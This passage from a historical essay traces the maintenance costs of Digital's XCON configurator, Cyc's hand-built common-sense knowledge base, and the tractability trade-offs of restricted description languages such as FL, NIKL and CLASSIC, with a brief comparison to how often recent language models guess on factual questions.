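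When R1 began to process real orders, the experts saw mistakes in its output and asked how it could have made them. The conditions they had left out usually seemed obvious once somebody explained them. McDermott suspected that configurers store their knowledge in a way that makes it hard to recall a condition when given only the action. They could recognise a mistake and say what they would have done differently, so he collected the exceptions by letting R1 make mistakes. For each mistake, he found the rule responsible, copied it and added a condition to the copy.

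*The Formative Years*, McDermott's 1981 history of the project, reports that this tripled the number of rules in five months. R1 needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task. The experts swore that they had told McDermott everything about two subtasks, so he wrote those parts as ordinary program code. They were wrong, and his team later had to replace the code with rules.

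Digital then tested R1 on 50 recent orders. Six experts examined the results, spending eight hours on the first order and about an hour on most of the others. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten of these were at a level of detail that human configurers did not work out. By April 1980 R1 had configured over 300 more orders, and the experts had rejected only nine.

The next eight months, from May to December 1980, went much worse. Staff at Digital's assembly plants filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The problems divided fairly evenly among five causes: wrong descriptions of parts, wrong rules, missing rules, input errors, and mistaken complaints. The first three were faults in R1, so if each report concerned one problem, R1 got roughly a quarter of its orders wrong.

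According to McDermott, this was because R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. His figures from the 20 sample runs support him. About a third of the rules fired on every order, and another third fired on none. Testing 50 orders therefore provides little evidence about exceptions that come up once in several hundred. Digital was also extending R1 to all its American assembly plants, and the average order had become more complex. A supervisor at the plant checked R1's diagrams before technicians used them, so Digital could learn from mistakes on live orders, which a hospital could not have done with MYCIN.

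The mistaken complaints also suggest that people who know a subject disagree about it. In about a fifth of the reports, a plant supervisor thought a configuration was wrong and the engineer who reviewed it thought it was right. A configuration can be tested by seeing whether the machine works. Medicine often has no such quick test, and the outside specialists who judged MYCIN accepted barely half of the prescriptions written by Stanford faculty. Whoever writes the rules for such a subject has to choose whose opinion to encode.

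Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who observed knowledge engineers in AI laboratories, offered a different diagnosis in *Engineering Knowledge* (1993). She found that the engineers tended to treat knowledge as something inside an expert's head that they could extract by asking the right questions. She thought this left out much of what people know from practice and from working with others. McDermott did write of "extracting" rules, and his history contains a good example of what Forsythe meant.

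About 20% of the orders that reached the plants were incomplete. R1 added the missing parts, which was one of the main reasons for building it. In July 1980 a plant manager complained that this made R1 less useful. The plant could not put in parts that the customer had not bought, so its staff assembled whatever they could and contacted the customer about the rest. The configuration experts had told McDermott correctly how to complete an order, but a different group of people knew what the plant did with an incomplete one, so even many more interviews with the experts might not have uncovered the problem. McDermott and two people at Digital fixed it in less than a person-month by making R1 configure such orders twice, once with the missing parts and once without.

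### From 250 rules to 6,200

| Date | Rules | What the program could do |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Configure simple orders, as a prototype |
| September 1979 | about 750 | Handle many exceptions |
| June 1980 | about 500 | Much the same, after a rewrite |
| December 1980 | about 850 | Handle incomplete orders, special customer requirements and floor plans |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Configure every VAX-11 model made in the United States |
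| 1987 | 6,200 | Configure a wider range, with about half the rules changing each year |

The number of rules dipped in 1980 because McDermott's team rewrote R1 in OPS5, a newer version of its programming language. They removed about 150 rules by merging duplicates, finding generalisations and simplifying strategies, and dropped another 150 that the new design did not need. Rule counts are therefore only a rough measure of how much knowledge a program contains. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge piece by piece was unavoidable but left a rule base that people found hard to follow, and he expected R1 to need further rewrites.

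Much of R1's later growth came from new demands. The program gained about 350 rules in the second half of 1980, but only about 100 supplied knowledge that problem reports had shown to be missing. The other 250 gave R1 new abilities. About 150 of them dealt with incomplete orders and special customer requirements, neither of which McDermott had planned for. The remaining 100 or so laid out the machine in the customer's room, a task he had postponed because R1 had no information about the room.

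The figures for 1987 come from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987). Changing half of 6,200 rules in a year means 3,100 changes, or about 12 a day over 250 working days, which is one every 40 minutes. Some changes may have been trivial and others may have taken days, so the figure is a better guide to how often rules changed than to how much labour the changes took.

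### First cost and upkeep

It helps to separate two costs that the word "bottleneck" runs together. The first cost is the work of getting the original knowledge into rules. Upkeep is the work of changing those rules as the world changes. If N is the number of rules, w the average cost of writing one, r the share that needs changing each year, and c the average cost of a change, then roughly:

first cost = N × w

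yearly upkeep = N × r × c

Suppose that changing a rule takes as much work as writing one. At XCON's rate of change, r = 0.5 a year, two years of upkeep takes as much work as writing the original rules, and upkeep continues for as long as the program is in use. At a rate of 5% a year, upkeep would take 20 years to reach the same total.

The rate r depends mainly on the subject. R1 encoded the fact that two panels cannot occupy the same space, which will stay true whatever Digital sells. The rule that a unibus adaptor needs an H7101 regulator is useful only while Digital sells that adaptor with that regulator. Digital's engineers and marketing staff decided how often such rules changed, and XCON's maintainers had to keep up. Better interviews would have lowered w without affecting r.

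R1's design did reduce the burden when Digital introduced a part that behaved like an existing one, because somebody could add it to the database without changing the rules. But a part with new constraints needed new rules, and so did a new model of computer. McDermott thought that Digital would probably never have adopted R1 if he had started with the older PDP-11 computers, which had vaguer constraints and more than ten times as many parts.

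Digital's staffing is consistent with upkeep being the larger cost. By December 1980 the group responsible for R1 had 12 people, so it used about as much labour in one month as McDermott had needed to make the program usable. The comparison somewhat exaggerates upkeep, because the group was also extending R1 to new models and new users, and only five of its members worked on the rules. But Polit, too, wrote that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system, and that a system will quickly become obsolete without it.

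Conventional software also needs upkeep, and in the 1980s businesses spent about as much programming effort maintaining old programs as developing new ones. But XCON also needed specialists in its rule language. McDermott admitted that a rule in R1's original language looked only remotely like its English equivalent, so an expert on VAX computers needed a translator to check it. Digital's maintainers took about three months to become proficient in OPS5, and Polit says the group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over. Digital later trained people for this kind of work with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

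### Why the rules became harder to change

In 1980 McDermott thought one of the main advantages of rules was that they were easy to change. A correction usually meant splitting one rule into two, and any side effects usually stayed within the same subtask. Seven years later, Soloway and colleagues wrote that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change.

The power-supply rules suggest how both could be true. P7 overrides P2 for unibus adaptors, but P2 doesn't mention P7, so read alone it appears to apply to every module. If a maintainer deleted P7 by mistake, P6 would still add the regulator to the order, but P2 would install the power supply without the regulator. To change one rule safely, a maintainer has to know which others compete with it. R1's subtasks had about eight rules each on average, which makes 28 pairs to consider. A subtask with 40 rules would have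 780. So c in the formula tends to rise with N, and a larger rule base takes more work to maintain per rule as well as in total.

Few people had faced this problem, because few expert systems had been in use long enough. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes a program that turned astronomers' proposals into the detailed parameters needed for scheduling, and calls it one of the very few rule-based expert systems ever to have entered operation.

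Digital responded by developing a new rule language, RIME ("R1's implicit made explicit"), and rewriting XCON in it. In R1, a reader had to infer a rule's purpose from its conditions and the rules around it. Subtasks had names but no description of what belonged in them. RIME had programmers organise rules by their role in solving a problem, such as proposing a next step, rejecting a proposal or carrying one out. Maintainers then knew where to look for competing rules.

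Bachant's *RIME* (1988) presented the language as a programming method and as groundwork for a tool that might one day automate some of the knowledge acquisition. She wrote that people understood XCON's task well enough to use the program every day, but that their understanding appeared incomplete for designing such a tool. Digital had been working on the task for about ten years by then.

Digital was still writing the new version when Soloway and colleagues assessed how much easier it might be to maintain, so their paper is evidence about RIME's potential, not about the hours it saved. RIME could improve only c. It could make each change easier and safer, but Digital's products would go on changing as fast as before. The same limit would apply to AI systems that write specifications, unless they also detected when the world had changed. AT&T later tried a different approach to the same kind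 of job, with a configurator written in a restricted description language.

### A cost that Digital could afford

XCON was a commercial success for years. According to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of lecture notes from Middlesex University, it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95% to 98% accuracy, and people reckoned that it saved Digital $25 million a year. A University of Auckland course text gives a higher estimate, attributed to Digital, of about $40 million a year in avoided mistakes, and adds that the program cost Digital many millions. Both accounts are second-hand, and any such estimate depends on how many mistakes Digital would have made without XCON. Digital also had a reason to report large savings, since by then it was selling computers for AI work and had a reputation as a leader in the field.

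Even the lower estimate of $25 million in savings comes to about $8,000 for each of the 3,100 changes. Digital would have saved money overall as long as the average change, with its share of other running costs, cost less than that. The bottleneck was a running cost that Digital could pay out of what the program saved.

Digital also had no better option for much of this time. Its conventional programs had failed, and the technical editors were slower, gave less detail and sometimes lost concentration. In terms of the alignment tax, no less restricted system could do the job more cheaply. The savings also depended on Digital's volume of orders, while the upkeep depended on how fast its products changed. A company whose catalogue changed as often but which had a hundredth of the orders would still have needed about 3,100 changes a year, with only about $80 in savings to pay for each.

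## Cyc: writing down common sense to cure brittleness

The teams behind MYCIN and XCON repaired their programs one rule at a time. In 1984 the AI researcher Doug Lenat began a project called Cyc in Austin, Texas, to remove the cause of the failures. He wanted to write down the everyday knowledge that expert systems lacked, such as the fact that people who die stay dead, and make it available to all of them. By 1995 Cyc's builders had written about a million statements by hand. They had moved to a far more expressive language than MYCIN's or XCON's and given up some guarantees to do it.

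### One cure for two problems

When people's specialist knowledge doesn't cover a problem, they fall back on more general knowledge, which is weaker but applies more widely. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, accepted McCarthy's account of brittleness and proposed that a program with a large base of general knowledge could do the same when its expert rules didn't apply. The base would hold encyclopedia facts, the common sense that encyclopedia writers take for granted, and detailed knowledge of distant subjects, from which the program could draw analogies.

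Cyc's designers expected the same knowledge base to ease the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Builders of expert systems often entered a new rule by copying a similar one and editing it. A program with a couple of hundred rules seldom contains a close match, but one with tens of thousands of entries usually would, so someone describing Britannia metal could copy the entry for pewter and change what differed. Each addition would make the next one easier, whereas XCON became harder to change as it grew.

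Their most detailed example deals with exceptions, which McDermott's experts had been bad at listing. A medical program might have the rule "if the doctor asks the patient 'do you have x?' and the answer is yes, then the patient has x". The rule looks sound to people because they know what an interview is. To the program, "asked in interview" is only a label that could be replaced with a code number without affecting how the rule works.

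Cyc would make the rule's writer explain the label by linking it to the concept of querying, which Cyc already represents as a kind of communication that also involves memory. Cyc stores the conditions that each depends on. Communication works only if the speaker wants to convey the message and the listener can understand it, and a memory is useful only if it is accurate. The program collects the conditions for every step of the interview and negates them to produce exceptions to the rule: the patient misunderstood the question, did not want to tell the truth or remembered wrongly, or the doctor misunderstood the reply.

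Nobody had to think of these exceptions while writing the medical rule, which is a real improvement over finding them through mistakes on live orders. But the program has derived only ways the rule could fail, and it still needs evidence about whether this patient is lying. The list of exceptions also has no natural end, because Cyc could break each step into smaller steps with their own conditions. Lenat and colleagues doubted that anyone could ever write the full script of a complicated real-world action.

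### Medicine as warfare

Cyc originally stored its knowledge in frames. A frame is a record about one concept, with named slots for its properties. To use an analogy between two subjects, the program matches their frames and looks for slots or rules that only one of them has.

Suppose Cyc has matched bacteria with enemy soldiers, infection with invasion, and drugs with weapons. The medical side has a slot called *susceptibleToDrugs*, and the military side has nothing similar. Cyc substitutes "weapons" for "drugs" and proposes a new slot, *susceptibleToWeapons*. It then has to work out what kind of thing the new slot describes:

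- *susceptibleToDrugs* applies to bacteria.
- The military counterpart of bacteria is enemy soldiers.
- So *susceptibleToWeapons* applies to enemy soldiers.

The analogy also works in the other direction. If there is a military rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy from within, Cyc can suggest a medical version and make most of the substitutions itself. A stuck medical program would then have a new approach to try.

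A rule can translate under this matching and still be false. A rule about negotiating a surrender would translate just as easily, even though bacteria can't negotiate. Lenat and colleagues knew that analogies could mislead. They noted that juries and doughnuts both come in twelves, and that treating nuclear weapons like conventional ones could be helpful in one situation and fatal in a nearly identical one. Their answer was to give Cyc more rules about when to trust each kind of analogy, but people would have to write those rules too. Using analogy safely would therefore depend on people foreseeing where it would fail, even though it was supposed to help in situations nobody had foreseen.

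### What a more expressive language cost

The 1985 plan assumed that AI researchers already understood enough about representing knowledge to start writing it down. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) later described several fundamental changes to the representation language.

A slot in a frame relates one thing to one other thing, as in "the colour of coke is grey". This made it awkward to express that Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio, that every married person married someone, or that one country believes another wanted something. Cyc's builders therefore moved to first-order logic, which has "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not" and allows relations among any number of things, and added some extensions. Unlike Horn clauses, the new language could express that a patient has one of two infections without specifying which.

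The extra expressivity made reasoning harder. No procedure can determine, for every statement in first-order logic, whether it follows from a given set of others. Lenat wrote that the team "gave up completeness of inference", the guarantee that the engine will find every conclusion its knowledge supports. In the house-wiring example, the engine could try all three rules and report that nothing more followed. But if Cyc fails to find a proof, the search may have stopped too early, so it is riskier to treat an unproved statement as false.

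Cyc's builders also stopped attaching a numerical certainty to each statement. They had seen builders of expert systems adjust the fourth or fifth decimal place so that one rule would narrowly outrank another, much as MYCIN's team had chosen certainty factors with the program's cut-off in mind. With dozens of people inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, the scheme would have become unmanageable. Cyc instead treats most statements as true by default, records that some are more likely than others, and compares the arguments for and against a conclusion.

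The largest change concerned consistency. At first the team tried to strip each statement of its context and pool them all. But even "you can usually see people's noses, but not their hearts" is wrong during heart surgery, and in total darkness you can't see noses either. *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006), a paper by Cyc's developers, illustrates the problem with a child who asks who Dracula is. The father answers that Dracula is a vampire, and a moment later says that vampires do not exist. Both answers are right, one about fiction and the other about the real world.

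A contradiction would have made a single pool of statements useless, so the team divided the knowledge base into contexts called microtheories. Statements within a microtheory have to agree with each other but may contradict statements elsewhere. Each microtheory lists its shared assumptions once. For example, "Fluorine is a gas" belongs to a microtheory that assumes normal temperatures and pressures. When Cyc uses a statement in another context, it must add any of the statement's assumptions that the new context lacks.

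Panton and colleagues thought a knowledge base of millions of statements could not be globally consistent, and microtheories are a sensible response. They also speed up reasoning, because the engine can ignore contexts irrelevant to a question. But they introduce a new kind of error, in which a program reasons in the wrong context. If a program uses the normal-conditions microtheory for a tank at −200 °C, it will conclude that the fluorine inside is a gas, when it is liquid. Each step of the reasoning is valid, and nothing in that microtheory shows that it doesn't apply to the tank.

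### A person-century of typing

Under the 1985 plan, a small team would first encode about 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, chosen to be as different from each other as possible, along with the common sense a reader needs to understand them. Between 1988 and 1993, a staff of 10 to 50 people would then add the remaining 30,000 or so articles by copying and editing. Lenat and colleagues estimated that data entry would take about 150 person-years at one paragraph a day.

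One of the first articles was about coke, the fuel. To understand its three sentences, a reader has to know that half a piece of coke is still coke, that people burn fuel to release energy at another place or time, and that industries run a process only if its products are worth more than its inputs. The team was surprised by how much of the missing knowledge concerned economics and human motives.

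In autumn 1985 the average article needed dozens of new common-sense frames. The team guessed that this would fall to about 0.1 per article after the first few thousand. The plan depended heavily on that guess, because 30,000 articles would need 3,000 new frames at 0.1 each but 720,000 at two dozen each.

By 1995 Lenat was measuring progress in concepts and statements instead of articles, so his figures do not show whether the rate fell as predicted. He reported that a person-century of effort had produced about 100,000 concepts and about a million hand-written statements. At 200 working days a year, that is around 50 statements per person per day, or one every ten minutes.

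Lenat thought the exact totals were unimportant. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, with a single general rule that two occupations are usually separate unless one is a kind of the other. Without that rule, the builders would have needed about a million more statements, such as "surgeons are rarely masons", which would have raised the total without adding any knowledge.

Upkeep was probably a smaller burden than at Digital, because facts about death and vision rarely change. The builders also kept fast-changing data, such as share prices, out of the knowledge base. Panton and colleagues describe a component that looks up such data in outside databases, so people only have to describe what each column means. But some everyday knowledge does go out of date. The 1985 paper points out that what people lie to their doctors about changes with social attitudes.

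The cost so far was within the original estimate, but Lenat wrote in 1995 that most of the applications he surveyed were not yet under way. The better developed ones included a system that found captioned images by meaning, and prototypes that combined or checked databases. The checking prototype could flag an employee who was recorded as hired before they were born, or who was listed as their own emergency contact.

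This last use is the best evidence for the 1985 hypothesis. Panton and colleagues describe an expert system that approved a car loan for an 18-year-old who claimed twenty years in the same job. Another program questioned a user about a rusty 1969 Chevrolet and diagnosed measles. A program that encodes roughly when people start work, and the fact that cars don't get diseases, can reject both results and so detect a limit that its specialist rules could not express.

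Cyc can do this only when the case contradicts something in its knowledge base. It would not have warned a physician that a plausible set of symptoms came from *Legionella*, because an unknown organism contradicts nothing there. The 1985 paper proposed a more demanding test, which was to connect Cyc to expert systems and measure how much they improved. Lenat's 1995 survey of applications describes prototypes and plans but gives no such measurement. In 2006, after two decades, Cyc's developers still described fully representing common sense as work to be done.

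### Was there an alternative to writing it by hand?

Lenat defended hand entry by arguing that the apparently easier routes depended on it. His example was that a program has to know how large boxes, writing pens and animal pens are to tell which kind of pen is meant in "the box is in the pen" and "the pen is in the box". So a program could not learn common sense by reading, because it needed common sense to read. People would have to supply the first million statements, and programs could take over some time in the mid-1990s. Lenat said that he and Shepherd had started out knowing they had little chance of success but saw no other way.

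One objection is that the team relied on introspection to find these statements, asking themselves what a reader must already know. Forsythe's criticism that knowledge engineers overlooked practical knowledge applies even more strongly here. XCON's experts could recognise a mistake in a printed configuration, but nobody has a complete record of common sense that would show what Cyc is missing.

Researchers who favoured learning from data rejected the whole approach. Saba's *Did We Just Replace the 'Knowledge Bottleneck' With a 'Data Bottleneck'?* traces their early-1990s movement to the brittleness of symbolic systems and the endless need for hand-made rules. Saba doubted that they had gained anything, since by some estimates data scientists spent almost 80% of their time preparing data. That complaint was fair for models that each needed a clean data set for one task, but it is much weaker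 for language models, which learn mostly from text people already wrote for other purposes.

Current language models, trained largely to predict text, also routinely resolve sentences like the one about the pen. Lenat had written that statistics and word frequencies do not resolve such sentences. His position was reasonable in 1984, when researchers had too little computing power and digital text to train such models, but training on text turned out to be another way out of the circle he described.

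### Breadth without knowing one's limits

Language models have made programs much easier to extend, which is half of curing brittleness. A current model asked about cholera will mention lost fluids, although nobody wrote a rule linking the two. A user who wants it to consider a newly discovered bacterium can paste in a description.

Panton and colleagues blamed the brittleness of expert systems mainly on their lack of common sense, which suggests that a program with enough common sense would also recognise when a problem was beyond its competence. Language models can be used to test that idea, because they have far more general knowledge than Cyc did.

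*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four, and those within a family differed only in details such as names or layout. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The paper also estimates how consistently a model would succeed, measured as how often it would get all four questions in a family right four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row. The five best averaged 86%.

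If a model that is right 97% of the time made its mistakes at random, it would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 61% of the time. The actual figure is 86%, which means that mistakes cluster. The best models are dependable on all but a few families, and 73% of all wrong answers involved visual perception. Clustered mistakes are better for users than random ones if users know where the weak spots are. Otherwise they are worse, because success on most simple tasks encourages users to trust the model on the rest.

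The researchers kept only questions that some model in an earlier panel got wrong, so these rates exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Individual human raters also made mistakes, scoring 91% on the original question in each family, though nobody asked them to repeat it. The exam measures whether a model is consistently right but doesn't test whether it can tell when it is wrong.

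The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis comes closer to measuring whether a model recognises its own limits. It asks models factual questions on many subjects and calculates how often they guess when they don't know the answer. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its successor Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although only one model had scored higher on factual accuracy.

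These models are all far broader than any expert system, yet their rates differ by a factor of almost 15. Breadth therefore cannot determine whether a model declines questions it cannot answer. Argon's 4% also shows that language models can decline most such questions, so the failure is not inherent in the technology. Developers have to aim for that behavior separately, and it can weaken as knowledge grows. From Argon to Carbon, correct answers rose from 48% to 58% of all questions, but wrong answers also rose, from about 2% to about 5%, because Carbon guessed more often on the questions it still could not answer.

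Developers may also gain more from making a model know more than from making it guess less. In the overall index Artificial Analysis (2026) uses to rank models, accuracy on these questions counts for 10% and avoiding guesses for 5%. With those weights, Carbon gained about a point from its extra accuracy and lost about a third of a point for its extra guessing.

A closed vocabulary gave users a crude warning that their input was outside what the system knew, as when MYCIN rejected the word "Legionella". A language model accepts any word and can always produce a fluent answer, so it gives that warning only if it has learned to.

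## Description languages restricted for the sake of guarantees

While Cyc's builders were giving up guarantees to gain expressivity, other researchers designed languages for defining concepts and left out any feature that could make a program's answers late or incomplete. This is the closest historical precedent for safety by restricted expressivity, because the designers accepted a weaker language in return for a guarantee. A program would find everything that followed from its definitions, and nothing that didn't, within a predictable time, but the definitions themselves could still be wrong.

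### Concepts, roles and subsumption

These description languages grew out of KL-ONE, a system from the late 1970s for organising knowledge into structured definitions. A concept describes a class of things, such as doctors. A role relates one thing to another, as *child* relates a parent to a son or daughter. One concept subsumes another if anything that fits the second definition must also fit the first, as "person" subsumes "person with at least one child". A program can derive this from the definitions, so nobody has to enter it.

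Programs used subsumption to place each new concept below the more general ones and above the more specific ones, a process called classification. A program asked for the area of a three-sided polygon could classify the description as "triangle" and use the formula stored with that concept. Classification also exposed duplicate definitions and definitions that nothing could satisfy.

Brachman and Levesque (1984), in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, studied how long it takes to compute subsumption in two small languages. The smaller one, FL⁻, has named concepts and three ways to build on them:

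- (AND c d) describes things that are both c and d.
- (ALL r c) describes things whose r's are all c, so (ALL child doctor) means "all of whose children are doctors".
- (SOME r) describes things that have at least one r.

Take two concepts:

A = (AND person (ALL child doctor))

B = (AND person (SOME child) (ALL child rich) (ALL child doctor))

To check whether A subsumes B, the program first merges B's two statements about all children into (ALL child (AND rich doctor)). Then it looks for a match in B for each part of A. "Person" appears in both. For (ALL child doctor), it checks whether "doctor" subsumes "rich and a doctor", which it does. So A subsumes B. B does not subsume A, because B requires at least one child, while a person with no children fits A, since they have no child who isn't a doctor.

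Brachman and Levesque proved that this method always gives the right answer in FL⁻ and that its number of steps grows no faster than the square of the descriptions' length.

### The construct that made subsumption intractable

The larger language, FL, adds one construct to FL⁻. The construct, (RESTR r c), limits the role r to those who are c, so (RESTR child male) means "son". With it, a user can describe a person whose sons are all lawyers. The addition seems small, since FL still has no "or" and no "not".

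But RESTR makes the program reason by cases. Imagine a parent who fits both of these descriptions:

- Every child of theirs who has a doctor among their friends is rich.
- Every child of theirs whose doctor friends are all lawyers is rich.

It follows that all the children are rich. A child with a doctor friend is rich by the first description, and a child with none is rich by the second, because "all their doctor friends are lawyers" is true of anyone who has no doctor friends. Neither description covers every child, so a program that compares definitions part by part will miss the conclusion. To reach it, a program has to split the children into two cases and check both. A definition can contain many such splits, and 30 of them can produce over a billion combinations.

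Brachman and Levesque showed how to translate any question about whether one sentence of propositional logic implies another into a question about subsumption in FL. A method that answered every subsumption question quickly would therefore do the same for logical implication, and computer scientists strongly believe that no such method exists. Subsumption in FL is co-NP-complete. Problems of this kind are called intractable because every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the question.

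It was hard to predict by intuition which additions would make subsumption intractable. Two other constructs, one for counting ("at least three children") and one for chaining roles ("child of a child"), looked at least as risky, but adding both to FL⁻ at once left subsumption tractable. A designer who wanted guaranteed tractability had to prove it for each combination of constructs.

### The argument for leaving things out

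Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, were concerned with the worst case because some users of a reasoning program can't act until it answers. A mathematician who gives a theorem prover an open problem can wait for months and then redirect it, but if a robot has to find out whether it is raining before it can act, and waits for a reasoning program to reply, one hard question could stop it until a person steps in. Speed on an average question did little to reassure them, since nobody could say what an average question was.

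They considered two alternatives to restricting the language. Better algorithms and hardware would let programs solve harder problems but would not guarantee anything. A time limit, after which the program answers "unknown", would guarantee an answer. But that answer would depend on the quirks of one theorem prover as well as on what the knowledge implied, so users could not say in advance what it should be.

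Restricting the language keeps the answers well defined, but it limits the kinds of ignorance a user can record. In Levesque and Brachman's words, expressive power determines "not so much what can be said, but what can be left unsaid". Neither Reiter's Horn clauses nor an ordinary database table can express that one of two things is true without specifying which.

Doyle and Patil (1991), in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, set out this position as an argument in four steps, which they called the restricted language thesis:

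1. A dependable knowledge base must draw only valid conclusions and must find all of them.
2. A general-purpose system must be quick enough for the most critical applications, which Doyle and Patil describe as "life-or-death".
3. The speed of classification should dictate the design of the language, because classification is the most expensive operation that most systems provide, and other kinds of inference can be reduced to it.
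4. General-purpose systems should therefore leave out any construct that could make correct classification unacceptably slow in the worst case.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Without it, a system that was usually fast would be good enough for most purposes, and there would be little reason to ban a construct because it occasionally makes a question hard to answer. The thesis is also blunter than Levesque and Brachman's own conclusion. According to the introduction printed with their paper, they held that no language is best and that designers can only choose more or less interesting points on the trade-off.

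The guarantee was also hard to obtain. Researchers had conjectured that KANDOR, one of the systems designed along these lines, classified both completely and quickly. Nebel (1988) proved that complete inference was intractable for KANDOR and for a similar system called BACK. He concluded that the same was true of any non-trivial description language.

### What NIKL's users could not define

Doyle and Patil based their reply on experience with NIKL, a successor to KL-ONE that researchers had used for several medical programs. They listed dozens of everyday concepts that are easy to define in ordinary logic but impossible to define in NIKL. One was essential hypertension, which is high blood pressure that is not due to any of the known causes:

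essential hypertension = hypertension and not secondary hypertension

secondary hypertension = hypertension and (renal or endocrine or … or drug-induced)

The full list had seven causes. NIKL had neither "or" nor "not", so a user could write neither definition.

NIKL let users mark two concepts as mutually exclusive and as together covering a third. These marks should have defined one concept as whatever part of the third the other left over, but the classifier ignored them. It therefore could not distinguish essential hypertension from hypertension in general, and would merge the two along with everything recorded about either. Advice meant for patients whose hypertension had no known cause could then reach patients whose hypertension came from kidney disease.

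The other option was to enter essential hypertension as a primitive, a concept with a name but no full definition. Many concepts, such as "cat", have to be primitives because nobody can give exact conditions for them. Doyle and Patil called primitives like essential hypertension "fake" because a definition did exist. A program can't infer what belongs under a primitive, so even if a patient's record ruled out all seven known causes, the program would not classify the case as essential hypertension until somebody told it to.

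Such gaps were common. A team rewrote ABEL, a program that diagnosed disorders of the body's acid and salt balance, in NIKL and found that fewer than a third of its concepts could be classified. The rest were entered as primitives, without full definitions, either because they had none or because NIKL could not express them. Designers of restricted languages had given up expressive power to speed up classification, which applied to only a minority of the concepts in this program.

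To keep meanings clear, these systems also had to classify by definitions alone and disregard facts about the world, which caused more trouble. A user could define a treatable disease as a disease with at least one treatment. But the fact that syphilis has a treatment is not part of what "syphilis" means, so the system would never classify syphilis as a treatable disease. Users had to write "treatable" into the definition of each such disease by hand and update those definitions whenever medicine changed.

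### How workarounds undid the guarantee

NIKL's users still had to finish their programs, so they put what the language could not express elsewhere. One method was to attach free-form data to a concept. The classifier stored these data but did not interpret them, so the program's own code had to find them and reason with them.

Doyle and Patil described how translation into NIKL, a less expressive language, affected two medical programs, ABEL and XPLAIN (which explained treatment with the heart drug digitalis). Both programs originally used the same language and the same notion of cause and effect, so they could share tools, including the one that generated English text. NIKL could not express much of what they needed, so the translators of each program invented their own workarounds, and the programs were no longer compatible. Smoliar and Swartout found working around NIKL's limits so burdensome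 that they wrote a more expressive language to replace it.

Workarounds also bring back the problem that the restriction was meant to remove. The time a user waits is roughly

total time = time in the restricted language + time in the workaround

and a limit on the first part is no limit on the total. If the workaround has to reason by cases about hypertension, it can take as long as an unrestricted classifier would have taken. It is also likely to be less reliable, since one programmer wrote it for one application and the system's consistency checks don't cover it. The restriction can therefore be enforced perfectly inside the language while the behaviour of the whole program gets less predictable.

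NIKL is a better test of what users lose through a restriction than of what they gain. Its designers built the language around an existing classifier instead of choosing constructs for which they could prove that classification would be fast. The classifier was quick, but it sometimes missed conclusions and could take exponential time in the worst case. NIKL's users therefore had most of the drawbacks of a restricted language without the guarantee. Doyle and Patil added that the missed conclusions had not seemed to matter in practice, which counts against the first step of the thesis.

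### Whether the worst case is the right measure

Doyle and Patil also argued that the guarantee would have been of little use even if NIKL had provided it. Whatever speed is guaranteed, some task will need a faster answer. Most questions also depend on stored facts, and the part of the system that handled facts often used full first-order logic, which ruled out any such guarantee, as it did in Cyc. The system could therefore still be slow to reply even if it classified quickly.

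Their broader objection was that designers cannot judge a system by its drawbacks without also weighing its benefits. They proposed judging it by its expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. By that measure, a program that answers nearly every question but is occasionally late can easily be better than one that is never late but cannot represent half of what its users know. The effort of forcing knowledge into an awkward language also counts against a system, so much of the alignment tax of a restricted language falls on developers before the system has answered any questions.

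They thought it was often enough to limit a construct without banning it. People understand sentences with one clause nested inside another but lose track after three or four levels, and natural languages manage without a rule against nesting. A description language could similarly allow a few short "or" statements. Users could also interrupt a question that was taking too long, as they can with most programs, instead of being stuck waiting like Levesque and Brachman's robot.

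These arguments are strong against restricting a *general-purpose* language, but much weaker against restricting a language for one dangerous job. Doyle and Patil themselves accepted that worst-case limits may be reasonable where a late answer has horrible consequences, and said that such applications need their own design criteria. Calculating expected utility also requires knowing roughly how often hard questions come up. Past experience makes this easy to estimate for ordinary users, but it is much harder to estimate if somebody is choosing questions to make the system fail.

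### AT&T's configurator

Soon after these complaints about NIKL, a restricted language succeeded commercially. This was CLASSIC, designed by Brachman and other researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories. In *Living with CLASSIC*, Brachman, McGuinness and colleagues (1991) wrote that it "intentionally limits what the user can say" so that it could draw all its inferences quickly. They expected it to be one component of a larger program, with other components doing the more complicated reasoning.

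AT&T used a version of CLASSIC to build PROSE, which configured telephone equipment much as XCON configured computers. In *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues described the first product PROSE configured, a switching system of up to nine seven-foot cabinets that could cost over a million dollars. Customers could order it in perhaps 100,000 different configurations. Before PROSE, a manually prepared specification generally took 7 to 14 days to reach the factory.

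One type of shelf in this system has seven slots, which two kinds of circuit board share. Some boards carry lines and the others monitor signals. Two of PROSE's rules for the shelf are:

line boards ≤ 7 − monitoring boards

line boards = (lines ÷ 28) − common boards

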